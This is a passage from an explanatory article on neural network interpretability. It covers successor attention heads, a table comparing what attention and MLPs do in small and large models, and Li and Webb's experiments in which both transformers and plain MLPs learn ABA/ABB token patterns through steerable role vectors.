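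The attention pattern plays no part in this calculation. A successor head would turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" even with a frozen pattern, because a fixed linear map can send each item in a list to the next. A head can therefore transform what it moves without any non-linear operation. In the clock algorithm, by contrast, the product comes from the attention weights.

The researchers also examined the head's behaviour on 128 passages of ordinary text. Cases where the next token was a successor accounted for 38% of the head's total improvement to prediction. The head also helped to complete acronyms and to predict later, non-adjacent items in a list. About 29% of the improvement fitted none of the researchers' categories. When this head mattered more than any other, it almost never copied a token. The researchers don't report what share of all heads behave this way.

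The table separates what these studies say about attention at each level.

| Operation | Can attention do it? | Small models trained on one task | Larger language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing associations | Yes, by proof | Stores some, but MLPs do most of it | Some heads link subjects to their attributes |
| Adding numbers | It can supply the products | Disputed for modular addition | Mostly MLPs in GPT-J, with help from a few heads |
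| Finding the next item in a list | Yes, with a fixed matrix | Not tested | Yes, in models of up to 12 billion parameters |

Results from the small models do not reliably predict results from the large ones in either direction. Attention may play a larger part in modular addition than in GPT-J's addition.

### An MLP that receives the whole text

These experiments all test whether attention does the MLP's job. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran the reverse test by removing attention altogether.

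The main task uses sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. After an example such as "cat dog dog", the model reads two new tokens, "sun tree", and has to continue with "tree". After "cat dog cat", the right continuation is "sun". The tokens change every time, so the model has to compare them with one another to find the pattern.

A 12-layer transformer learned this with the help of three early attention heads. At the third token of the example, these heads attend to the earlier token that matches it and write a vector for that earlier token's role, A or B. The vector is much the same whatever the tokens are. The heads therefore do more than move information, because their output represents a relation between tokens rather than the tokens themselves.

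To test whether the model uses such a role vector, Li and Webb calculated the average difference between its activations for the two patterns. They added this difference to the activations while the model read an ABA example and counted how often its answer switched to the one for ABB. They also tested the reverse. With a varied enough vocabulary, the switch rate reached 100%.

They then trained a plain MLP on the same task. It has no attention heads. Instead, the embeddings of all 16 tokens, with 64 numbers each, are joined into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which four residual blocks process as a whole. The flip rate was 100% in all five runs. A deeper version of the MLP reached the same rate on another task, where the input is something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the correct answer is "tall". On the first task, the MLP needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000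 for the transformer.

This does not contradict the position claim, which is about how a transformer connects its MLPs, not what MLPs can do. This network's first matrix is applied to all 1,024 numbers at once, so every neuron can combine tokens from different positions. The image classifier MLP-Mixer also uses MLPs to combine information from different positions.

Variety in the training data mattered more than the architecture. When each token always had the same role in training, the flip rate fell in both kinds of network, and both networks failed on reversed roles when the vocabulary was small. Li and Webb also tried several changes to the transformer's attention, such as using one matrix for queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or higher on average.

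The result is stronger evidence that the MLP can find the pattern than it is of how the MLP finds it. In the transformer, the researchers changed the vector at a single position, while in the MLP they had to change the hidden vector for the whole sequence. A switch in the answer shows that this vector encodes the pattern in a form the network uses, but not that the MLP finds the pattern the way the attention heads do. Li and Webb leave that question open. The MLP also has separate weights for each of its 16 positions, so it needs new weights to process a longer text. An attention head applies the same matrices at every position, so it can move information across texts of different lengths.
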